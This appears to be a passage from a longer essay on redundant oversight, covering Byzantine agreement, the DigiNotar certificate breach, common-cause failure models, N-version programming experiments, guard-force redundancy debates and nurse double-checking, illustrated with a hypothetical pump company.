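The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon gave the best-known reason for keeping such problems within one team. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

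If each part added carries a 1 per cent chance of interruption, Tempus adds all 1,000 parts without interruption in only about 44 of every million attempts. Hora must complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but he succeeds at each about nine times in ten. Each interruption loses Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about five. Simon concluded that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora, but his estimate compares only the work lost to interruptions. Counting every part added, including those that stay in place, gives a ratio of about 2,000, which would still ruin Tempus.

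Simon's other main idea is near-decomposability. He imagined a building whose rooms have thick walls between them and thin partitions inside. If the temperature varies across the building, it evens out within each room in hours but takes days to even out between rooms. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it responds only to their average temperature. Simon thought departmental boundaries work much like the walls.

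He was explaining how complex systems form and behave, but his argument extends easily to the containment of faults. The extra links in a lattice let warnings bypass a negligent manager, but they also let mistakes bypass a sensible one who might have stopped them. Suppose each of the pump company's examiners raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of designs. In the tree, each manager hears from two examiners and receives at least one false alarm on 19 per cent of designs. In the lattice, each of the three senior reviewers hears from all four examiners, and the figure rises to 34 per cent. If a faulty test bench produces nonsense, it wastes the time of one manager in the tree, but of both managers and the director in the lattice.

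Boundaries also make faults easier to find. Simon illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who can test only the whole combination needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, he needs about 500. Similarly, an examiner who can test the battery on its own learns much more from a failure than one who can test only the finished pump.

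Simon and Dodds and colleagues would judge the loss of a leader differently. Simon observed that when Alexander the Great died, his empire did not disintegrate completely but broke up into some of the large states from which he had assembled it. Simon would see this as showing the strength of stable units, while Dodds and colleagues' measure would count it as a disaster because the largest connected piece shrank. The right measure for an oversight body that loses its leader depends on whether it needs its inspection teams to combine what they know or only to keep working separately.

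Simon's argument also supports less authority than it may seem to. By "hierarchy" he meant any system made of units within units, and he expressly included systems in which no unit is subordinate to another. Two inspectorates that work separately, where neither answers to the other, have the boundary he describes, though together they form a lattice. His argument is strongest where hazards stay inside a unit. The pump's fault lay between the battery and the software, so separating the hardware and treatment departments hides the hazard instead of containing it.

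### Reviewers who lie

Unlike an absent reviewer, a corrupt one can deliberately approve a dangerous product, so the decision rule matters more than the number of reviewers. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt. Under parallel approval, where any one reviewer can approve the product, the chance that at least one will do so for a bribe is 9.6 per cent with ten reviewers and 63 per cent with a hundred. Each added reviewer gives an attacker another person to try, and an attacker who can look for the weakest reviewer does not have to rely on chance.

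Under serial approval, a briber has to win over every reviewer, which is nearly impossible with three independent reviewers, but a single corrupt reviewer can block a rival's safe pump or demand money for a signature. A majority vote of three resists both kinds of abuse, since the chance that two or more are corrupt is only 0.03 per cent. The vote works only if everyone counts the same votes, and a corrupt reviewer can prevent that by telling different people different things.

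Computer scientists analyse this as the problem of Byzantine agreement. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagined a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants, some of whom may be traitors, as may the commander himself. They set two requirements:

- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they follow the order he sent.

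Three people cannot meet these requirements if one of them is a traitor. Suppose lieutenant A receives an order to attack, and lieutenant B tells him that the commander said "retreat". A can't tell whether B is lying or the commander gave them different orders, because he sees the same messages in both cases. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, if B is loyal and received an order to retreat, B has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

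A fourth person solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what he heard, and each then follows the majority of the three reports. If one lieutenant lies, the two honest reports outvote him. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same reports and reach the same decision. A group needs 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* liars, so four members can tolerate one liar and seven can tolerate two. An open ballot needs only 2*f* + 1 voters to keep an honest majority. The extra members are needed because liars can privately tell different members different things.

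The number of messages also grows quickly with the size of the group. With the method that Lamport and colleagues describe, four members exchange 9 messages, seven exchange 156 and ten exchange 3,609. Approximate agreement, in which the loyal lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, still requires more than two thirds of the group to be loyal.

The result assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that everyone can tell when an expected message has not come. The basic version also assumes that each member can speak directly to every other. If some cannot, the group needs enough separate paths that traitors cannot control the messages between loyal members. An organisation whose examiners can communicate with one another only through a single manager fails this condition, however many examiners it has.

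Signatures make the problem much easier. If nobody can forge a loyal member's signature and anyone can verify it, three people can cope with one traitor, and a larger group can cope with any number, provided the loyal members can still reach one another. The lieutenants can expose a commander who signs two conflicting orders by comparing them. In the pump company, a signed test report that reaches the director unaltered similarly protects him from a manager who would misstate what the examiner wrote.

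Agreement does not make the message true. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty instrument can supply a meaningless reading, and their method can only ensure that every non-faulty computer uses the same reading. Four honest reviewers who agree on a false test log will all release the pump. They need a second source of data, such as another test bench.

### Web certificates

The web's certificate system shows what happens when an intruder gains the power to sign. A browser connecting to a bank's website needs proof that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. The proof is a certificate signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. Browsers trust many authorities and generally accept a certificate for any site from any one of them, which is a form of parallel approval. An intruder who compromises the weakest authority can therefore impersonate the bank, even if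 the bank chose its own authority carefully.

In 2011 an intruder compromised DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach, reconstructed the events in *Black Tulip* (2012). The intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and hired security specialists. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the intrusion, but it had missed a certificate covering Google's sites. Someone posted that certificate publicly on 28 August. By then, attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran.

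DigiNotar had boundaries of the kind Simon recommended. Its network had 24 internal segments, and nobody could reach the certificate servers directly from the internet. But its firewall rules allowed many exceptions, and the intruder tunnelled through other machines and took control of all eight certificate servers. The logs were mostly stored on those same servers, and the intruder tampered with them too. The break-in therefore corrupted both DigiNotar's power to approve certificates and the record that would have revealed its misuse. Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but could not say that the list was complete, because the absence of a suspicious log entry did not prove that nothing had happened.

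The warning could also reach others only through DigiNotar itself. *Operation Black Tulip*, a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticised the company, which went bankrupt after the attack, for not immediately telling its customers or the government about it.

Work on a remedy began the same year. According to *Certificate Transparency*, Google engineers submitted a draft in 2012 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. The draft led to a standard for public certificate logs. Before an authority issues a certificate, it submits a preliminary version to a log and receives a signed receipt. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without valid receipts. agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* explains that monitoring services download the logs and help site owners spot certificates they did not authorise.

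An intruder who wants a browser such as Chrome to accept a rogue certificate has to publish it in the logs. This keeps the evidence off the certificate authority's own servers and lets people be warned through a channel the authority doesn't control. The logs don't approve or refuse certificates, and any authority can still sign one for any site.

A 2025 case shows that public checking can catch unauthorized certificates, but sometimes late. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina CA, a little-known certificate authority, issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the internet address of Cloudflare's service for looking up website names. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says that the company learned of them through its vulnerability reporting programme and a public mailing list on certificate transparency.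 CyberInsider's *Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 DNS privacy risked by unauthorized certificates* credits the security researcher Youfu Zhang with the first public report, on 3 September 2025. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had abused the certificates, and an attacker would also have had to divert internet traffic to exploit them. But the report came about a year and a half after the first certificate was issued. For most of that time nobody raised the alarm, although many people could have looked, including the owner of the address.

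Outsiders find other faults too. In 2026, a third party noticed that HARICA, a Greek certificate authority, had for about a month been issuing certificates that departed from its own published rules, according to a report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2026), the public tracker where authorities disclose their mistakes. Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy* concerns 5,079 certificates with a receipt from a log that covered the wrong dates. A problem report and a public discussion group brought that error to light.

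Users may still not find out that an attacker has intercepted their traffic. After the interception of jabber.ru, a messaging service, in 2023, a contributor to Google Groups' *Certificate Transparency* forum pointed out that the system would not have alerted users, because the certificates were correctly logged. A browser checks that a certificate is in a log, but it cannot determine whether the site's owner asked for it. Only someone who watches the log and knows which certificates are genuine can recognise the false one.

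Logging also had gaps. Google required it for the most strictly vetted certificates from 2015 and for ordinary ones from 2018, but DigiCert, a large certificate authority, explains that the requirement covered only certificates meant for browsers. Google's Chrome programme set 15 June 2026 as the deadline for authorities to log every certificate. DigiCert ended its customers' right to opt out two weeks earlier, as it announced in *Logging all public trust TLS/SSL certificates to CT logs*. An intruder controlling an authority's servers would not obey that rule, so software that does not check for logging receipts could still accept an unlogged certificate.

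The extra requirement also causes false stops. The site agwa.name reported finding sixteen authorities in one week that had mishandled a change in the logs and issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. Visitors to their customers' sites would see a warning that the connection was not private, even if the site was genuine.

Many parties can watch the logs, but the power to punish an authority lies mainly with browser makers. Cloudflare notes that Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another authority, after November 2024. In June 2025 The Hacker News reported that Chrome would also drop Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock because of their conduct. Google also publishes the list of logs that much other software relies on. When Google changed how it publishes that list, DigiCert warned in *Use only current Google-provided Certificate Transparency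 Enforcement Libraries* (2026) that checking tools from other suppliers would stop working. One company's decision can therefore disable the check in software that depends on Google's list.

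## Failures that several checks share

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several checks fail for the same reason. For example, certificate-log checking tools from different suppliers can stop working at the same time when Google changes how it publishes its list of logs. The three pump reviewers each miss 20 per cent of hazards. If their errors were independent, all three would miss only 0.8 per cent of hazards, but they may all miss the same hazard if they rely on logs from the same test bench.

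The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) defines a common-cause event as one in which a shared cause directly leaves two or more components in a failed state at about the same time. The definition excludes cascading failures, in which one component's failure causes the next. Analysts also look for a coupling mechanism, which explains how one cause reached several components. The components may share a power supply, stand in the same room, or depend on the same maintenance crew and the same faulty manual.

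### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to quantify shared failures. It assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures, β, comes from causes that disable every component in the group at once, and that the other failures are independent. If each of *n* reviewers can veto a design and misses a share *m* of hazards, together they miss about β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)ⁿ.

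Suppose a tenth of the pump reviewers' misses are shared. Each reviewer's 20 per cent miss rate then consists of 2 per cent of hazards that everyone misses and 18 per cent that the reviewer misses independently. Three reviewers together miss 0.02 + 0.18³, or about 2.6 per cent of hazards, more than three times the figure for fully independent reviewers. Five miss just over 2 per cent, and adding more reviewers cannot bring the figure below 2 per cent. A second test bench that cut the shared fraction from a tenth to a twentieth would bring the figure for three reviewers down to 1.7 per cent, so it would help the company more than hiring any number of people to read logs from the first bench.

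*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites earlier work on hardware that found some data for values of β between 0.07 and 0.4, so a tenth is not a pessimistic assumption. Across that range, the three pump reviewers would miss between 2.0 and 8.2 per cent of hazards. The paper also repeats that work's example of a system that needs two of its three components and must fail less than once in a thousand demands. Each component could fail about 18 times in a thousand if failures were independent, but only about 5 times with realistic shared failures.

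Littlewood doubts that β, the fraction of a component's failures that are shared, stays constant as components improve. It would if better testing removed shared and individual faults at the same rate, but shared faults may be of a different kind that testing tends to miss. In that case β rises as the components get better, and improving each one separately does little to make the system more reliable. He found little hard evidence for either possibility.

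### Hazards that are hard for everyone

Reviewers can also fail together even when they share no bench, manual or manager, because some hazards are harder to see than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled this for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification, and defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. Programs by two randomly chosen programmers will both tend to fail on the difficult inputs, even if the programmers work in complete isolation.

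The chance that two checks both miss is

(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The first term is the probability that the checks would fail together if they were independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies between cases, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. Checks that rarely fail can therefore still fail together more often than independent checks would, if their few failures fall on the same cases.

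Suppose 80 per cent of pump hazards are easy and a reviewer misses 5 per cent of them, while the other 20 per cent are hard and a reviewer misses 80 per cent of them. One reviewer misses (0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.8), or 20 per cent of all hazards, as before. Two reviewers both miss (0.8 × 0.05²) + (0.2 × 0.8²), or 13 per cent, which is the 4 per cent for independent reviewers plus 9 per cent, the variance in the miss rate across hazards. Three reviewers all miss about 10 per cent. If the first reviewer has missed a hazard, the chance that the second also misses it is 65 per cent, because the first miss suggests that the hazard is hard.

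| Reviewers, each with a veto | Independent errors | A tenth of misses shared | Some hazards hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

In the last column, misses keep falling as reviewers are added, but slowly. It would take fifteen of these reviewers to match the miss rate of three independent ones. If each of the fifteen had a veto and their false stops were independent, they would block 79 per cent of safe designs.

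A majority vote does even worse on these hazards. If their errors were independent, three reviewers voting by majority would miss 10.4 per cent, but here they miss 18.5 per cent, hardly better than one reviewer. Five miss 18.9 per cent, and the rate approaches 20 per cent as the committee grows. Most reviewers are wrong about a hard hazard, so a larger committee is more likely to outvote the few who see it.

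Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in their hypothetical cases. In one, seven programs were the best number, and adding more made the system less reliable. In another, 60 per cent of programs failed on each of a subset of inputs, and voting with any number of programs was less reliable than using one. They thought such cases were unlikely. In the case they considered more realistic, no more than a tenth of programs failed on any input, and voting helped a great deal. But a system still needed seventeen programs to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the programs had failed independently. They chose these distributions of difficulty to illustrate the model because nobody had yet measured a real one.

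### Different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all programmers come from one population, so cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. The chance that two such programs fail together is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their difficulties, which measures whether the same cases are hard for both methods. If the cases that defeat one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair fails together less often than two independent checks would.

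The pump company could pair its log reader with an electronics examiner who runs the pump on a dying battery. Suppose she misses only 4 per cent of the hazards that are hard for him, but 24 per cent of the ones he finds easy. Like the log reader, she misses 20 per cent overall. Together they miss (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.24) + (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.04), or 1.6 per cent, while two log readers would miss 13 per cent.

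That is a favourable case, and Littlewood thought negative covariance was unlikely in practice. If the second examiner instead misses 60 per cent of the log reader's hard hazards and 10 per cent of his easy ones, she still misses 20 per cent overall, and the pair misses 10 per cent. That is well above the rate for two independent reviewers, but about the same as for three log readers. Littlewood concluded that, other things being equal, two different methods do better than two samples of the same one. This may not hold if the second method is much less accurate.

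Improving the reviewers can make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in software, where debugging makes programs more reliable but may make them less diverse. If the pump company trains all its examiners on the same collection of past faults, each will improve, but they may all come to overlook faults that the collection leaves out.

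### The experiment with 27 programs

The best-known test of independence concerned N-version programming, a technique for making software reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The design is the same as von Neumann's triplicated machine, with programs as the components. Its advocates hoped that people working separately would make different mistakes. Some also proposed to reduce testing by running two versions side by side and treating any output they agreed on as correct.

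In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and the tests differed between versions so that they would not remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million simulated cases and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

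The individual programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 130 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, with a test statistic of about 100 against a threshold of 2.33.

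A common background does not explain the result, because the shared faults involved programs from both universities. One program from Virginia failed together with one from Irvine 325 times. Some students had misunderstood the same piece of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which was unsafe because of the computer's limited precision. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others had made. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, although the researchers could not tell whether people make many similar mistakes or whether testing mainly removes the unusual ones.

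These faults also show a weakness in Landau's argument that an organisation finds its errors by comparing results. If two programs both omit the 180-degree case, they give the same wrong result, which looks like confirmation.

Redundancy still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version of the program and 0.00004 for a vote of three, about a seventeenfold reduction. The individual failure rates suggest that the reduction would have been more than six-hundredfold if the versions had failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested versions of only one small program, and they warned that the result might not extend to others.

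Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. These critics argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment had measured a casual process carried out by "classroom programmers", and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, the critics had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, since programs with different faults can fail on the same input, and they had found several such cases in their own data. They also pointed out that the UCLA group had published no failure rates for that experiment, and that the programs in the UCLA group's earlier experiments had been less reliable than their own.

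The better evidence on this point came from a NASA experiment that used a development method close to UCLA's. Four universities produced twenty programs, and a group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, ran them on 921,000 inputs. The group also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently, even though the development process was more careful. Voting again brought a large improvement, since the average program failed on 0.6 per cent of inputs and a vote of three failed on 0.02 per cent.

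For the most critical software, testing cannot settle the matter. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare, and that the subjective arguments are too weak to take its place. Interest in the technique has returned now that language models can write extra versions cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports. (A later section asks whether such models make the same errors.)

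### Can redundancy make things worse?

Shared failures reduce the benefit of extra checks. The sociologist Charles Perrow, author of *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that redundancy can also do harm. Extra safety devices make a system more complex, so its parts can interact in ways that nobody planned and operators do not understand. Backups can also hide faults, because the system keeps working after one part has failed.

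Adding a check can create new hazards. Suppose the pump company's second reviewer needs an extra connector in the case to run her test. The connector lets water into 1 per cent of otherwise safe designs, and neither reviewer checks for this. Out of 1,000 designs, of which 50 are hazardous, one reviewer would release 10 hazardous ones. Two reviewers who share a tenth of their misses would release only 2.6 of the 50. But they would also approve about 770 otherwise safe designs, and the connector would make nearly 8 of those hazardous, bringing the total back to about 10. Knight and Leveson mention that extra hardware components can likewise make a whole system less reliable.

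Perrow's point about hidden faults holds even when the second check does no damage. If the company has one reviewer and he stops reading the reports, the number of hazardous designs released rises from 10 to 50, and the company will soon notice because of the injured patients. If it has two independent reviewers and one stops reading, the number rises from 2 to 10. Patients are safer with two reviewers both before and after the lapse, but the company is less likely to notice it. A lapse that goes unnoticed is a latent failure. Human reviewers may also read less carefully because they know a colleague will read the same report, as the next section discusses.

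Engineers respond to shared and hidden failures with diversity, separation and a deliberate search for common causes. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedures give examples of each:

- An emergency water system with two motor-driven pumps and two full-capacity turbine-driven pumps can survive a design fault that disables both motors.
- A broken steam pipe can disable a turbine-driven pump, but its heat won't reach motor-driven pumps in another part of the plant.
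- Technicians service three pumps in successive months and test each one a month after its service. They will probably find a mistake made on the first pump before they repeat it on the third.

The last example also deals with hidden faults, because the technicians test each pump separately instead of checking only that the system still delivers water. A company can test its reviewers the same way by separately giving each one a design with a known fault.

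Analysts cannot find every common cause on a diagram. The procedures describe rooms on different floors that look separate but are connected by unsealed cable conduits. Moisture can run down the conduits and disable the equipment below, so the procedures recommend visiting the plant. Similarly, two of the pump company's examiners may report to different managers but take their data from the same bench.

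These remedies do not fully answer Perrow, because two kinds of pump need two maintenance procedures, and two kinds of software need something to compare their outputs. Designers can make the comparison fairly harmless where stopping is safe. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red whenever the programs disagreed. A fault in one program then caused a false stop, though a fault in both could still go unnoticed. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a harder case, such as flight control, where there may be no safe state and a disagreement is itself a failure.

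### Counting shared failures in nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry measures how often redundant equipment fails together. Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause events for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and updates its estimates every five years. Analysts use those estimates to calculate the risk at each plant (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*).

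Most of these calculations no longer assume that a shared cause disables every component in a group. They use alpha factors, each of which is the share of failure events in which a given number of components in the group fail together. If 100 failure events occur in pairs of pumps and one of them disables both pumps, the alpha factor for two is 0.01. The estimate for one class of motor-driven pumps is 0.0107, so about 2 per cent of individual pump failures are shared. This is well below the older range for β of 7 to 40 per cent, although those figures covered other equipment.

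The alpha factor also depends on the cause of the failure. For the same pumps, it is 0.035 for environmental causes such as heat or debris, 0.019 for human error and 0.015 for design faults. Plant operators had objected to the Commission's use of a single average to assess a particular incident, because the average includes causes that played no part in it. Separate figures for each cause meet that objection, but they pool data from dissimilar equipment, and their categories often do not match the fault under investigation. For now, separate figures for each type of component are preferred. Valves and strainers, for example, are more prone to shared failure than pumps.

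Digital control systems need different treatment because one faulty controller can disable many pieces of equipment that have nothing else in common. US requirements for redundant and diverse digital designs mainly address this risk. Ma and colleagues recommend that analysts trace each of these dependencies individually instead of using an average for all of them.

Recorded common-cause events fell from 164 in the five years 1997–2001 to 13 in the four years 2017–2020. Events in which the whole group failed completely fell from 25 to 2. Engineers hope diversity and separation will produce such a decline, but the counts alone cannot establish its cause. The decline also leaves analysts with less and less data, and Ma and colleagues expect that meaningful estimates may require a new method.

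## How people check when they know that others check too

Unlike a spare pump, a person may work differently when a colleague is doing the same job. Most models of redundancy leave this out because they give each reviewer a fixed miss rate. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding people can make each person, and sometimes the whole group, less effective. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that doing so might reduce security.

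### Sagan's three effects

Sagan called the first effect common-mode error, another name for common-cause failure. He worried that an added component can itself bring down all the others. Each extra engine on an airliner makes it less likely that every engine will stop, but could also explode and destroy the aircraft. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, illustrates this with an aircraft whose engines are deliberately unreliable. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and any one working engine can keep it flying. The aircraft then crashes on 10 per cent of flights with one engine, 2.8 per cent with two, 3.0 per cent with three and 3.9 per cent with four. Boeing used the same kind of analysis, with far more reliable engines, when it chose two engines for the 777.

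A guard can turn out to be an insider who helps the attackers, much as an engine can explode, and a larger force is more likely to include such a guard. Sagan gave an example in CISAC's 2017 panel discussion *Insider Threats*. In 1984 the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi faced death threats after a crackdown on Sikh separatists. Her security staff wanted more guards and asked whether to restrict Sikhs. She refused and named a Sikh guard, Beant Singh, as her favourite. He and one of the added guards arranged to be on duty together, and they shot her.

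Social shirking means that people take less care because they expect others to make up for it. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman compares it to bystander apathy, in which people are less likely to report a crime when more of them have witnessed it. He suspects the same effect in the 2004 crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in the spacecraft's reviews, and Norman thinks a smaller group might have caught the error. The crash alone cannot confirm this, since careful reviewers could also miss a fault that their documents did not show.

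Overcompensation means that people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan cites research on childproof caps for aspirin bottles, which led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. He explains the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 in the same way. Each critical joint in its booster rockets had two rubber O-rings, so that the second would seal the joint if hot gas burned through the first. Four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, at first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. Sagan writes, in passages reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, that they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold had made both rings less resilient, and both failed. Other explanations of the decision stress the pressure to launch or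 NASA's habit of accepting known risks. A later section discusses NASA's oversight in more detail.

### Bunn's reply

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another and gave more reasons why a larger force could perform worse. If a plant puts more guards on duty by making its existing guards work longer hours, they get tired. If it hires in a hurry, it may cut training and background checks. But Bunn pointed out that these arguments only show that managers should think carefully about the size of a guard force, not that extra guards are useless. Sagan had not recommended against hiring more guards.

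Extra guards can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants told investigators that they would probably run from an attack because they would be badly outgunned. They would have more reason to stay in a force large enough to win. A larger force has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody does a critical task alone. It is also less vulnerable to a single traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the fight becomes four against four, whereas a force of twenty would still outnumber the attackers nineteen to four.

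Bunn also showed how much Sagan's result depends on the assumption that each added guard reduces effectiveness by a fixed amount. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so with six guards everyone's effectiveness is zero. Bunn instead assumed that each added guard leaves everyone with 85 per cent of their previous effectiveness, or 95 per cent in a milder version. The table gives the resulting chance that at least one guard is effective, assuming that guards succeed or fail independently.

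| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Over 99% |

Bunn thought multiplication was more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run those sites evidently don't believe that six guards are worthless. But neither he nor Sagan had public data on the true curve. Bunn also doubted that a single percentage could describe how effective a guard force is, because a force that easily defeats three attackers may lose to ten.

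He proposed to collect data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already hold, in which both sides carry equipment similar to laser-tag guns. These exercises are limited as a test of shirking, because the guards know when one is under way and are likely to be more diligent than usual. In 2017 Sagan said that the exchange had made both men recognise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats. They later edited a book of case studies.

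### A simulation of the three effects

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built a computer model in which managers hire guards whenever security seems too low, and added Sagan's effects to it. The simulation supported two of those effects.

Common-mode error made the policy backfire. In the model, managers can supervise only a limited number of guards, and infiltrators get in more easily once the force exceeds that number. Security rises at first but starts to fall before it reaches the target. The managers respond by hiring as many more guards as the budget allows, which lets in more infiltrators.

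Shirking wasted guards and made infiltration worse, but did not cause a collapse by itself. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that each guard's effectiveness falls to 70 per cent when a site has 1.2 times the guards it needs, and levels off at 55 per cent when it has twice as many. At a site that needs ten guards, twelve would do the work of 8.4, and it would take about 17 to do the work of ten. Overcompensation, in which managers opened more risky facilities whenever they felt secure, did not backfire by itself either, but it left the system vulnerable to infiltrators later.

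In the simulation, security returned to the target when managers expanded supervision along with the guard force. All these results follow from effect sizes that Ghaffarzadegan chose, so the simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent but does not measure how often real guard forces behave this way.

### How much shirking cancels out a second check

At the pump company, one reviewer working alone misses 20 per cent of hazards. If two reviewers can each veto a design and their errors are independent, the pair misses a fraction *x*² of hazards, where *x* is each reviewer's miss rate. The pair is no better than the lone reviewer once *x* reaches about 45 per cent, since 0.45² is about 0.2. Each reviewer therefore has to become more than twice as likely to miss a hazard before the second check is worthless. With three reviewers, the break-even miss rate is 58 per cent.

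Good checkers can slacken even more before a pair loses its advantage. If a lone reviewer misses 1 per cent of hazards, a pair does better as long as each member misses less than 10 per cent. If only the second reviewer slackens, while the first still misses 20 per cent, the pair can't do worse than the first reviewer alone.

False stops make the comparison less favourable to the pair. If each reviewer still blocks 10 per cent of safe designs, the pair blocks 19 per cent, so at the break-even point the company misses as many hazards as it would with one reviewer and has nearly twice as many false stops. The free-rider model in *Redundancy and Reliability* also implies that a larger team can be less reliable than a smaller one, even if the extra members cost nothing. Whether this happens depends on how much effort people save by relaxing and how much reliability they lose.

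### Nurses who check each other's medicines

Some of the best measurements of how people check in pairs come from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose and verifies the details for herself. In a primed check, she already knows her colleague's answer, for example because he read the dose aloud and asked her to confirm it.

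In a study by Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to children in hospital. The nurses carried out over 90 per cent of the double checks that the rules required, but only about 1 per cent were independent. Nearly all the rest were primed, and primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. A double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) review this and other studies in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*.

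Errors were fewer and less serious when nurses did a double check that the rules did not require. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have chosen to make. But the nurses who ask for an optional check may also be more careful to begin with, and an observational study can't easily separate the two explanations.

Koyama, Maddox and Li (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, only three of which were of good quality. One of these linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only whether nurses did the checks. Most studies that compared double with single checks did not establish whether the double checks were independent. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, replied that hospitals should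 still use independent checks judiciously. This reply is fair, because a lack of good studies cannot show that independent checks fail.

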